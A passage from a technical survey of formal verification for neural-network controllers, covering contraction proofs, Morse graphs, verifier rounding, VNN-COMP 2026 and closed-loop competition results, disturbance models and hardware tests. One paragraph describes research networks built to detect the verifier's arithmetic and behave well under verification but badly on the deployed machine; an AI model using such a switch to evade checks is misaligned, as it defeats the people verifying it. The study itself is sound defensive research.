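A closed loop is contracting in a region if any two trajectories there approach each other at some minimum rate. The proof uses the slope of the motion instead of the value of V. In the running example, the slope is negative only up to 0.88, so with ordinary distance the loop contracts on less than half of its region of attraction. Trajectories from 1.5 and 1.6 both converge to 0, but they first move apart. A metric that counts distances near the edge as longer can extend the proof closer to the edge.

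Harapanahalli and colleagues train one network as the controller and another as such a metric. Their test system is a quadrotor with ten state variables: position, velocity, thrust and three angles. The certified region spans 10 metres either side of the origin in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. Training started with a region 1 per cent as wide and enlarged it in 100 stages. The final training check is also the proof. Training took 644 seconds, including 62 seconds to compile the program.

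Two features keep the computation short. First, the region needs only 100 boxes, because only the roll and pitch angles are divided. Second, a theorem by Jiří Rohn reduces the number of matrices to test for each box. Interval arithmetic produces a 10 by 10 matrix of intervals, and testing every combination of their upper and lower ends would mean more than 10³⁰ matrices. Rohn's theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 20 state variables, the reduced number would be about a million.

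Contraction helps with following a moving target, which a Lyapunov function for one equilibrium does not cover. The quadrotor's command is the planned command plus the difference between the network's outputs at the actual and planned states. If the metric meets an extra condition, the quadrotor's distance from the planned path shrinks exponentially.

But Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that the region is invariant, so the guarantee holds only if a tube around the path stays inside the region. The region is narrowest at its limit of 22.5 degrees, or 0.39 radians. Their simplest bound on the metric divides this by √50, which gives a tube that covers a starting error of at most 0.056, or less than 6 centimetres if only the position is wrong. The exact tube could be wider, but it is difficult to compute.

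In simulations, flights starting from points across the whole region still reached the planned path, including some that left the region on the way. This is encouraging evidence for the controller, but the proof does not cover the flights that left. It also assumes no limit on the size of the network's commands.

### Morse graphs

The methods so far start from an equilibrium or path that the designer already has in mind. A Morse graph instead surveys the whole state space and can reveal an attractor, a set that draws in nearby trajectories, that nobody was looking for. Vieira and colleagues build one in four steps:

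1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. Draw an arrow from each cell to every cell that its states could reach in a fixed time.
3. Group cells that can reach each other through the arrows. A cell with an arrow to itself also counts as a group. Every equilibrium and oscillation lies in some group.
4. Record which groups lead to which others. Any attractors lie in groups from which no arrows lead to another group.

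If every route from a cell ends in one such group and passes through no other, the cell belongs to its region of attraction.

With a sampling period of ln 2, about 0.69 time units, the running example moves from x to 2x - 2 tanh(x) at each sample. Cells of width 0.5 already find the group around 0. However, the cell from 1 to 1.5 maps to the range from about 0.48 to 1.19, which overlaps the cell itself, so the graph can't rule out that a trajectory stays there. Smaller cells remove this false group:

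| Cell width | Cells between -2.5 and 2.5 | Starts proved to reach the group around 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | up to 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 20 | up to 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | up to 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 500 | up to 1.90 |

Behaviour near 0 poses no difficulty because the claim is weaker. With cells of width 0.01, the state ends up within 0.01 of 0, but the graph does not show whether it converges or oscillates there.

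Vieira and colleagues tested controllers for a pendulum (two state variables), a car that cannot reverse (three) and an acrobot, a two-link robot with one motor (four). For learned controllers, the graph recovered 98.5 per cent of the pendulum's region of attraction and 100 per cent of the car's, as estimated by long simulations on a fine grid. A neural Lyapunov method recovered 30 per cent for the pendulum and 91 per cent for the car. With a classical linear controller for the car, the graph recovered nothing, because the cells were too coarse and a single group covered 74 per cent of the state space. This failure is safe because it doesn't wrongly include any states, whereas several of the competing methods included states from which the car leaves the permitted area.

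These results are strong numerical evidence, but not proofs. To draw the arrows, Vieira and colleagues simulate the corners of each cell and add a margin based on how much the motion can stretch distances. The theorem requires an upper bound on this stretching, but they have only an estimate. A reachability tool could make the arrows rigorous by enclosing the motion of each cell, but would require much more computation. The acrobot alone took between one and two billion simulation steps.

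For robots with many state variables, *MORALS* (2023) builds the graph in a compressed, lower-dimensional state space. The graph describes the compressed motion, so a statement about the robot itself also requires a bound on what the compression loses.

### Choosing a certificate, and what to do without one

The ranges below come from the calculations for the running example and are not a general ranking of the methods. For instance, a tighter polynomial description of tanh would extend the sum-of-squares proof beyond 1.5.

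| Method | What it proves | Range of abs(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary check | the state never leaves | 1.90 |
| V = x² with cells | convergence to 0 | 1.90 |
| Sum of squares | convergence to 0 at a stated rate | 1.50 |
| Contraction, ordinary distance | any two trajectories approach each other | 0.88 |
| Morse graph, width 0.01 | arrival within 0.01 of 0 | 1.90 |

An engineer can also combine a small certificate with a finite-time enclosure. If a tool proves that every trajectory that starts between -1.5 and 1.5 is within 0.1 of zero after five time units, the slope argument can prove convergence from there. The certificate then needs to cover only the states within 0.1 of zero.

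A failed search for a certificate leaves the verdict at *unknown*. The verifier may have found a state where V increases, but this refutes only V and not the controller. Consider the stable system

x₁' = -x₁ + 10x₂,  x₂' = -x₂.

The function x₁² + x₂² increases along the system's trajectory at the state (1, 1), but x₁² + 100x₂² decreases along trajectories everywhere except at the origin. The second function therefore proves convergence from every state. Checking it only on the square from -1 to 1 would prove convergence only from its largest sublevel set inside the square, which covers 8 per cent of the square's area.

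Every asymptotically stable equilibrium of a smooth system has a Lyapunov function, but the search may not cover functions of that form, or the bounds may be too loose to confirm it. Detailleur and colleagues cite a result that deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even when the controller has a single neuron, so no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently.

The states where the check fails, like undecided boxes, are good starting points for simulations. If a trajectory from one of them settles somewhere else, validating an equilibrium or periodic orbit there disproves convergence. If all the trajectories return, the engineer can retrain V on those states, give it a more flexible form, or lower the level c until the sublevel set excludes them. If none of this works, the finite-time proof still holds, but only up to its horizon.

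## From the certified model to the machine that runs

All the proofs so far are about equations. A proof applies to a machine only if the verifier's arithmetic was sound, the processor runs the network that the verifier analysed, and the equations allow for everything the plant and its sensors can do.

### Rounding in the verifier

INTLAB and CAPD round every bound outwards. Many fast network verifiers compute their bounds in ordinary floating point instead, so rounding can make a bound too tight, usually by a tiny amount. A verifier stops refining a subproblem as soon as the bound clears the threshold, however narrowly, so a proof with millions of subproblems may include some that pass only because of rounding.

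The VNN-COMP results of July 2026 show how often verdicts go wrong for any reason. Ladner and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Of the 13 tools, only PyRAT's description mentions floating-point soundness, and only for runs without a graphics processor. Eight tools lost points in the main track:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Main source |
|---|---|---|
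| Agate | 955 | invalid counterexamples, after a late bug |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted images of digits |
| SobolBox | 2 | both on generated camera images |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts overstate the number of false proofs, because they include refutations without a valid counterexample. The cause of a penalty is slightly clearer in SAT ReLU, because its designer built it from logic formulas with known answers, 50 true claims and 50 false ones. CORA proved all 50 true claims and refuted 49 of the false ones, so its penalised answer was either a reported proof of a false claim or a counterexample that failed the check. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples placed where standard searches are unlikely to find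 them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, and their tool lost points on one of its 60 problems.

A tool with no penalties isn't necessarily sound either. ACT got full marks for proving all 200 claims about two small transformer image classifiers, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most claims with known counterexamples, so a program that always printed "verified" would also have got full marks. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples. The competition credited it with 204 proofs, although its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

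Rounding also affects counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample that satisfied the constraints only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both results would be correct under the rules. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by up to 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers no longer let the counterexample overrule another tool's proof.

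### Rounding in the deployed network

A verifier that rounds outwards may still be wrong about the network that runs on the machine. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, where the bounds contain the network's exact output, from practical soundness, where they contain the output the deployed processor computes.

In single precision, which stores 24 binary digits, the result of 16,777,216 + 1 - 16,777,216 depends on the order of operations. A processor working from left to right loses the 1 in rounding and gets 0. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 1. A verifier that uses this second order with outward rounding gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a machine using the first order would compute.

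Someone could build such a sum into a network as a switch, so that the network behaves well in the verifier's environment and badly on the machine. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic in this way, and the networks misled every verifier they tested. This matters if a network's supplier has a reason to cheat. Since these networks were built to deceive, the result doesn't show how often an ordinary controller would go wrong by accident.

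For an ordinary controller, a simple bound gives the rough size of the rounding error. If a neuron adds 20 weighted inputs whose absolute values sum to 10, single precision changes the result by at most about 0.000012, regardless of the order of addition. An engineer can carry such errors through the layers and treat the total as an unknown disturbance to the command. In the running example, a command error of 0.00001 moves the edge of the recoverable tilts by only about 0.000012. The bound can become very loose in deep networks, and Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute in general.

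### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs with bugs of their own. Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write one of them, Vibecheck, over two months. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026 with no penalised answers, which is encouraging, but checking such a program line by line would be a huge task. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that the verifier output a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check, so that only the checker has to be correct.

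A small example shows what a certificate contains. The ReLU controller -2 clip(x) includes the neuron y = max(0, x - 1). To prove that y stays below 0.6 for every x up to 1.5, we assume that y ≥ 0.6 and split on whether the neuron is active.

- If it is active, y = x - 1. Adding x - 1 - y = 0, 1.5 - x ≥ 0 and y - 0.6 ≥ 0 gives -0.1 ≥ 0, which is impossible.
- If it is inactive, y = 0. Adding -y = 0 and y - 0.6 ≥ 0 gives -0.6 ≥ 0, which is also impossible.

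The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers for the sums, which are all 1 here. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the general form, a tree that copies the verifier's case splits and has a list of multipliers at each leaf. Finding the tree can take hours, but checking it requires only addition and multiplication. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions, so that the checker can use exact arithmetic and avoid rounding.

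The verifier Marabou has a built-in proof checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) also reports a first formally certified checker for network verification. Faster verifiers often simplify the network before analysing it, a step such proofs didn't cover. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) add a second proof showing that the simplified network bounds the original, but they call the work preliminary. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP.

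A closed-loop proof also needs certified statements about the plant. Immler's verified solver shows that a proof assistant can handle differential equations, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) connects proof assistants with network verifiers through a language called Vehicle. The proof assistant doesn't check the results from Vehicle or the network verifier, so the proof relies on both being correct. Such a certificate also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so the processor's rounding must be accounted for separately.

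### Reading a result sheet

People can also make mistakes when they write up the results. In the attitude-control problem of the 2026 closed-loop competition, a network turns a rigid body. The specification is that, for three seconds, six state variables must never all lie in certain ranges at once. Sasaki and colleagues write, "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." Taken literally, this means the goal is to find a counterexample, but CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all report the specification as verified. The sentence is probably wrong, since three separately written tools gave the same result and their tables list the task as "avoid".

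The immrax entry is harder to interpret because it is *falsified* in the table but verified in the text. A later remark that continuous feedback can change the outcome here supports the table, though its writer may have relied on the table. If the specification is false for continuous feedback, some trajectory enters all six ranges at once. The immrax developers describe a run that violates the specification for the single pendulum, but for attitude control they give neither a starting state nor a time. The falsification therefore has no visible evidence, and the verdict should count as unresolved. The code is public and the run takes about a second, so repeating it would be easier than trying to resolve the discrepancy from the text.

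The same report suggests some habits for reading any result sheet:

- Turn each tick into a full sentence that names the property, the initial set and the type of feedback.
- For each *falsified*, look for a starting state, a time and a rigorous enclosure of the trajectory.
- Compare the table with the text. JuliaReach's quadrotor row says *unknown* after 9.5 seconds, but the text reports a proof in 10 seconds for an initial set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions. That is 10⁻¹² of the original volume, and the time in the table probably belongs to this smaller problem.
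- Match the names. CROWN-Reach has a row called "Balancing", which isn't one of the 12 problems and presumably means the cart-pole.
- Don't read a missing row as a failure or a success. immrax lists 6 results and CORA 23.

### Errors that every tool shares

Agreement between tools can't reveal a mistake in equations they all use. The attitude-control problem describes the body's orientation by three Rodrigues parameters, ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃, whose equations follow from geometry. If a body has turned only about its first axis and keeps spinning about it, ψ₂ and ψ₃ stay at zero. But in the equations that Sasaki and colleagues print, ψ₂ and ψ₃ both start to grow at a rate of 0.5 when ψ₁ = 1 and the spin rate is 1. The printed equations have the sum of the squares of all three parameters in places where the correct ones have products such as ψ₁ψ₂.

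The equations for the spin also imply moments of inertia of 4, 2 and 1. No rigid body can have these, because the largest moment can't exceed the sum of the other two. If the tools' files contain the printed equations, the three proofs are still valid and still compare the tools fairly, but they don't apply to any satellite.

Other problems in the set deliberately simplify the physics. Both pendulums and the airplane have a gravitational acceleration of 1 instead of 9.81. Unless the units are rescaled to match, a real pendulum of the same length falls about three times as fast. The airplane's network directly commands forces and torques, including the aerodynamic forces, whereas a pilot or autopilot moves control surfaces and adjusts thrust.

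### Adding disturbances, sensor errors and delays

When the equations have the right form but leave something out, a disturbance set can account for what is missing. The engineer adds an unknown term w to the equations, gives its range, and requires the specification to hold for every w in that range, even if w changes from moment to moment. A sensor error e is added to the network's input instead, because it affects the measurement and not the plant itself.

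In the running example, suppose an unknown force w of up to 0.1 acts on the plant. For positive x, the worst case is a constant outward push, which gives

x' = x - 2 tanh(x) + 0.1.

This is negative only for x between about 0.101 and 1.791. If instead the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, the worst case is that the network receives x - 0.1, and x' = x - 2 tanh(x - 0.1) is negative for x between about 0.201 and 1.891.

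| Addition to the model | Recovers from tilts up to | Settles within |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.915 | 0 |
| force up to 0.1 | 1.791 | 0.101 |
| sensor error up to 0.1 | 1.891 | 0.201 |

The sensor error barely shrinks the set of recoverable tilts, but the state can stay off target by up to twice that error. Both kinds of uncertainty have the same limit, about 0.533. Above it, the worst case can drive the state away wherever it starts, so no proof of recovery is possible.

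Modeling delay requires extra state variables. If the network takes a whole sampling period to compute its command, the tool stores the previous command as part of the state. In the running example, the equilibrium at 0 is stable with sample-and-hold for periods below 1.10 time units, but a delay of one period lowers that limit to ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

### Testing the model against recorded motion

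An engineer can use recordings of the machine to choose the disturbance set. For each recorded step, the engineer starts the model from the measured state, applies the recorded command, and computes every state the model could reach with the assumed disturbances. If the next measured state is not one of these states, the model is wrong or the disturbance set is too small.

Suppose the machine in the running example starts at 0.5 and holds the command -0.924 for 0.1 time units. The model predicts 0.4554. If the recording shows 0.4620, a constant disturbance of about 0.063 would explain the difference, so a disturbance range of ±0.05 is too small and ±0.1 is large enough. If the measurements are not accurate, the comparison also has to include the sensor's error at both ends of the step.

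A model is reachset conformant if its reachable sets contain all the measurements. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to neural networks built as analog circuits, whose weights vary slightly from chip to chip. Two properties of the transistors explain most of the variation, and a polynomial describes how each weight depends on them. CORA then takes seconds to bound the outputs for the whole range of variation, whereas simulating 1,000 variations took up to a day. The resulting sets contained 97.8 to 99.5 per cent of the simulated outputs, so the model wasn't fully conformant.

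Larger sets cover more chips but make proofs harder. A network that classifies breast tumours gets 98 per cent of the test cases right without variation. The tool could still prove 95 per cent correct with sets that cover two standard deviations, but only 27 per cent with three. The same trade-off applies to a controller. A disturbance set wide enough to include every recording may be too wide for the tool to prove anything, and it would still cover only the conditions under which the recordings were made.

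### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis with uncertain states

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) handles sensor errors by working backwards from failure. It defines a function V(x, t), the smallest distance to the failure set that a trajectory from state x at time t reaches before the deadline if the errors are always as harmful as possible. Distances inside the failure set count as negative.

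1. At the deadline, V is just the current distance to the failure set.
2. One small step earlier, choose the error that moves the state towards the lowest V. The new V is the smaller of this value and the current distance.
3. Repeat this back to the starting time.

States where V is zero or negative are unsafe. In the limit of small steps, this procedure becomes a differential equation for V, which Lin and colleagues solve on a grid of states. For a neural controller, they first use α,β-CROWN to bound every command the network could give for the possible state estimates. They then assume the command could be anything within those bounds, which makes the result more cautious.

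The test case for the method is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the sideways position p and heading θ from camera images, and a fixed formula computes the turning rate as tan(-0.013p - 0.44θ). A constant error of 0.1 radians in the estimated heading would shift the aircraft's resting position by 0.44/0.013 × 0.1, or about 3.4 of the 10 metres allowed.

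The error range comes from test images made in a flight simulator. The aircraft is safe if the range covers 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, but not if it covers 99.7 per cent. About one image in 300 falls outside the 99.68 per cent range. At ten images per second, with independent errors, nearly half of all 20-second runs would include such an image. The proof doesn't cover those runs, though a single such image may do no harm, since the analysis already assumes the most harmful error in the range for the full 20 seconds.

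The second test is a simulated lunar rover that estimates its position from camera images. In the dark, the position error grows by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction. The rover can reset the error to zero by switching on its headlights, but this uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues used V to compute how long the rover can safely drive without lights from each state. They also ran 10,000 simulations from every grid state, with random errors and a conventional planning controller, but these missed many unsafe states, probably because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the worst errors add up in the same direction.

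On a simplified rover problem, the set-based tool NNV marked 1.9 to 3.2 times as much of the state space as unsafe as the grid-based method of Lin and colleagues did. Part of the difference comes from wrapping, because NNV enclosed the states in a new box at every step. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Lin and colleagues call their result a formal guarantee but give no bound on the error of solving the equation on a grid. Such an error could change the verdict when the difference is as small as 99.68 against 99.7 per cent. As with splitting, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

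### Controllers that see images

When a network steers an aircraft from camera images, analysing the closed loop requires a model of the camera. No simple equation gives the image from the aircraft's position, because light, weather and the texture of the runway also affect it. One solution is to train another network, a generator, to produce the image. Its inputs are the aircraft's state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, that represent everything else that affects the image. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network from state to command, which ordinary tools can analyse.

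VNN-COMP 2026 includes a taxiing controller of this kind. The combined network has only four inputs: the sideways position, the heading error, and two latent variables between -0.8 and 0.8. For each region of states, the task is to prove that the command stays within a given margin of a linear function. A closed-loop analysis can then replace the image network with the linear functions and treat the margin as a disturbance. Nine tools solved all 60 tasks.

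Such a proof covers exactly the images that the generator can produce for the given inputs. If the training images showed only a dry runway by day, the generator might not produce a wet one at night for any value of the latent variables. To extend the proof to the machine, one would need to show that every real image is within some distance of one the generator can produce for the same state, and to verify the controller for all images within that distance of a generated one. One can test the first condition on real images with known positions, but no finite set of them can prove it.

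In another VNN-COMP problem, one network generates an image of a car at a given distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the tools must prove that the two distances agree. Such a proof has a related weakness, since the two networks were trained together and could share a mistake that their agreement wouldn't reveal.

Lin and colleagues treat perception as a bounded error, which avoids the generator but requires a reliable bound. Both methods assume that the test images are representative, but this assumption is easier to see with a bounded error because the bound is a single number that an engineer can compare with new recordings.

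### Tests on hardware

In their 2020 case study *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues ran a verified controller on a small real car. The network steers the car using a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the walls in many directions. Unlike a camera image, these distances can be calculated from the car's position using geometry, so the model can include them without a generator. The researchers trained a dozen networks and found that verification could handle about 40 laser rays, whereas a typical scan has 1,081.

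On the real car, verified networks tended to drive safely where the surroundings resembled the model. The model left out faulty laser readings, and these limited how far the proofs applied to the car. With only a dozen networks, the result is modest evidence that verification predicts behaviour on hardware, and it applies only while the assumptions hold.

More recent work often stops at simulation. Lin and colleagues used simulated images and a simulated rover, and the chips of Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues existed only in a circuit simulator. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes two projects closer to hardware. In one, an underwater vehicle follows pipes or cables and interprets sonar images with neural networks. Its developers verified the networks and parts of the closed loop, and they use reachability analysis during operation to account for changing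 conditions such as currents.

The other project involves a robotic arm that grasps space debris. The researchers wrote down 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the object in the right place, and checked them with proofs and with monitors, small programs that watch the system while it runs. The monitors caught faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. Tests on a physical arm also revealed hardware limitations affecting requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

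A monitor can check the assumptions of a closed-loop proof in the same way. In the running example, it would compare each measured state with the model's prediction and calculate the disturbance that explains the difference, as in the test against recordings. If the disturbance exceeds 0.1, the proof no longer covers the machine, and a backup controller or a human can take over. The backup controller needs its own proof for the states in which it may have to take over.

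## How large a controller can be handled

The yearly closed-loop competition is the best public measure of what verification tools can handle. Sasaki and colleagues report that in 2026, four tools were tested on 12 problems on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. The organisers don't rank the tools, and each team chose its own settings for each problem.

The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers each. The airplane's controller has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6). The quadrotor's controller has about 9,300 parameters (weights and biases), and the spacecraft docking controller, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, has about 68,000.

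Several problems come in more than one version, with different controllers, pilots or starting speeds, which makes 23 cases in all.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown | No result listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

Between them, the tools settled every case except spacecraft docking and the cart-pole, which CORA verified only for a smaller initial set.

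These verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025, on the same problems and server. The main change is that JuliaReach became faster. Its time fell from 40 minutes to 14 for the double pendulum, and from 232 seconds to 66 for the TORA cart with the ReLU controller. Part of this gain may only reverse a considerable earlier slowdown caused by changes to the Julia compiler.

The organisers kept the old problems because several remain open. This makes it easy to compare results between years, but the results can't show how the tools would perform with more than 12 state variables or with larger networks.

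| Problem | State variables | Horizon | Commands | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | verified, 8.0 s | verified, 10.5 s | verified, 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | verified, 5.2 s | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 7.2 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s |
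| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown, 9.5 s |
| Docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | unknown, 95 s | none listed | unknown, 7.5 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | smaller set only, 227 s | unknown, 6.5 s | none listed |

The airplane has 12 state variables, but its specification is false, so we learn little from it about how hard a proof with 12 variables is. The only proofs of that size in the competition are for the quadrotor.

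### The quadrotor

The quadrotor starts level and without rotation. Each of its three position coordinates and three velocities can start anywhere between -0.4 and 0.4. The network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and updates its command every 0.1 seconds.

CORA proved the specification in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes, even though it processed them in parallel. JuliaReach's proof covers only a trillionth of the initial set's volume. Covering the full set this way would take 10¹² runs, or about 300,000 years if they ran one after another at ten seconds each.

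All three tools analysed the same plant and network, so the number of state variables can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is how each tool represents its sets, since CORA's sets preserve the link between state and command.

CROWN-Reach cut all three position coordinates into eight pieces. These coordinates don't appear on the right-hand side of any of the plant's equations and influence the motion only through the network, so the cuts probably served mainly to tighten the bounds on the network's commands.

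### The cart-pole and the docking spacecraft

The cart-pole has only four state variables, but it needs a long and precise proof. The cart starts within 0.1 of the middle of its rail, and the pole within 0.1 radians of upright. From 8 to 10 seconds, the position, the angle and the angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The controller issues one command every 0.02 seconds, so the enclosure must remain usable through 400 commands before this period and 100 more during it.

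CORA's proof covers only 40 per cent of the required width in each dimension. Covering the full set would take three such boxes per dimension, or 81 in total. If each took as long as the one CORA verified, the whole proof would take about five hours. This is optimistic because CORA's box lies around the upright position, where the motion is nearly linear, and the outer boxes could be harder to verify.

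No tool has verified the docking problem as stated. A spacecraft approaches another from 99 to 150 metres away, and for 40 seconds its speed in metres per second must not exceed

0.2 + 0.002054 × distance in metres.

Sasaki and colleagues say that the problem remains unsolved because of this nonlinear limit, the only one of its kind in the competition. Another reason may be that the spacecraft can start very close to the limit. At the nearest corner of the initial set, the distance is 99 metres, so the limit is 0.4033 metres per second. The highest initial speed is 0.3960, which leaves a margin of only 0.0074. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms, so if a tool's upper bounds on the thrust in both directions are 0.1 newtons too high, the computed speed can rise by 0.012 in the first second, which is more than the whole margin.

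Halving the initial velocities raises the margin 28-fold, to 0.205. This is probably why JuliaReach could prove the specification for the halved velocities.

CORA has a more basic problem with docking. Its computed sets "explode" over time, even though the simulated trajectories look stable. The plant is linear, so its equations cause almost no error, and the growth must come from the bounds on the network or from the way CORA combines them with the plant.

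### Coverage in discrete time

CLIPPER works on the Euler version of the problems. Akinwande and colleagues report that it solves 10 of 12 cases, more than any of the five tools they compare it with. The competition also has 12 problems, but Akinwande and colleagues leave out the double pendulum, VerticalCAS and the cart-pole, and count the different controllers for TORA and the navigation task as separate cases.

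"Solved" also has a broad meaning here. Four of the 12 specifications appear to be false in discrete time, and for these a tool gets credit for computing a reachable set at all. Counting only proofs makes CLIPPER's lead smaller:

| Tool | Cases solved | Proofs among them |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 |

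CLIPPER failed on the quadrotor and on docking, and so did every other tool in the comparison.

CROWN-Reach's low score is weak evidence about the tool. Akinwande and colleagues had to modify it for discrete time, and they use the same mark for program errors and overly imprecise results. In continuous time, CROWN-Reach verified six of the cases it failed here, including the quadrotor.

Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures on the airplane and attitude control to the number of state variables, since its sets take more computation as the dimension grows. The continuous-time results don't fit this explanation well, because CORA verified attitude control in five seconds and the quadrotor, which has twice as many state variables, in 33 seconds.

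### What makes a problem hard

**State dimension.** Splitting takes more computation as the number of state variables grows, but a tool that needs few splits can handle many variables. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) computes reachable sets for a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables and 18 commands. Over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position coordinates as the spread of 100,000 sampled trajectories. The computation took about as long as it did for one quadrotor.

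Two features make this swarm easier than its 72 variables suggest. The quadrotors influence one another only through a spring-like pull towards the swarm's centre, so the problem is close to six separate problems with 12 variables each. The uncertainty in position and velocity is also only 0.05, compared with 0.4 in the competition. According to the paper, tightness depends increasingly on the structure of the system and on refinements such as splitting.

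A larger initial set makes verification harder because every nonlinear function, in the plant as well as in the network, becomes harder to bound. The clearest example is the quadrotor, where JuliaReach verified the small set in ten seconds but could not verify the large one.

**Number of control steps.** Each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, so errors compound. If each step widens the enclosure by 1 per cent relative to the true set, the enclosure is 1.6 times as wide as the true set after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail on the cart-pole because its commands are so frequent.

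Controllers without a neural network run into the same limit. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) studies controllers that use gradient descent to solve a small optimisation problem at every control step. The analysis has to follow each gradient step and the motion of the plant, which adds variables and makes the sequence longer. The test systems were a two-dimensional quadrotor and a cart-pole. The paper calls for new techniques for high dimensions "especially over long horizons". It also recommends designing the controller with verification in mind, for example by using fewer gradient steps.

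A controller is much easier to verify when the plant is linear. The competition's quadrotor equations are nonlinear, multiplying velocities by up to three sines and cosines. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) tests its method on a quadrotor with six state variables and linear equations. The controller has two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and about 1,400 parameters. At each step, the method finds how far the next state can go in several directions, and these limits form a polyhedron around the reachable set.

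Researchers have therefore used "quadrotor" for problems of very different difficulty, with six linear equations, six nonlinear equations for motion in a vertical plane, or the full 12 equations. Comparisons of results should rely more on the equations and the size of the initial set than on the name.

**Shape and margin of the specification.** A tool can check a box-shaped safe set one variable at a time. In the docking problem, the speed limit depends on distance, so a tool that bounds the two separately must assume that the highest speed occurs at the shortest distance. The initial set does contain this combination, and the tools need speed bounds accurate to less than 0.01 metres per second from the start.

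The competition gives mixed evidence on how much the size of the network matters. In the unicycle problem, CLIPPER's main difficulty was bounding the plant. In the docking problem, the plant is linear and the network seems to be the obstacle. The docking controller has about as many neurons as the unicycle controller, but they are tanh neurons, which are curved everywhere, and the initial positions range over 36 metres in each direction. The difficulty a network adds depends on how curved it is over the set in question, and its number of neurons is a poor guide to that.

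### Why 400 dimensions were possible for one point

Kuehn and Queirolo proved statements about networks with 400 units, while 12 state variables are hard for the closed-loop tools. The proofs can handle larger networks because they only cover a tiny neighbourhood of a single point, where a nonlinear system is almost exactly linear.

A tanh neuron might add up 400 state variables, each with a weight of 0.1. If the variables are all within 10⁻⁶ of zero, the neuron's input is within 0.00004 of zero, where tanh differs from a straight line by at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the variables can be up to 0.4 from zero, as in the quadrotor problem, the input can be anywhere between -16 and 16. That range covers practically the whole curve, which no straight line approximates well.

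For an almost linear system, the main work is matrix algebra. Kuehn and Queirolo's largest system has 1,202 unknowns, and inverting a matrix of that size takes a few billion operations, which a modern computer does in seconds. Doubling the number of unknowns multiplies the work by about eight. Splitting a wide set into smaller boxes scales far worse, because halving every variable's range gives 4,096 boxes for 12 variables and about 10¹²⁰ for 400.

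A local proof also checks one set of equations once, without following any motion, whereas the quadrotor proof passes an enclosure through 50 commands. The person doing the local proof can shrink the neighbourhood until the check succeeds, but in a closed-loop problem the specification fixes the initial set.

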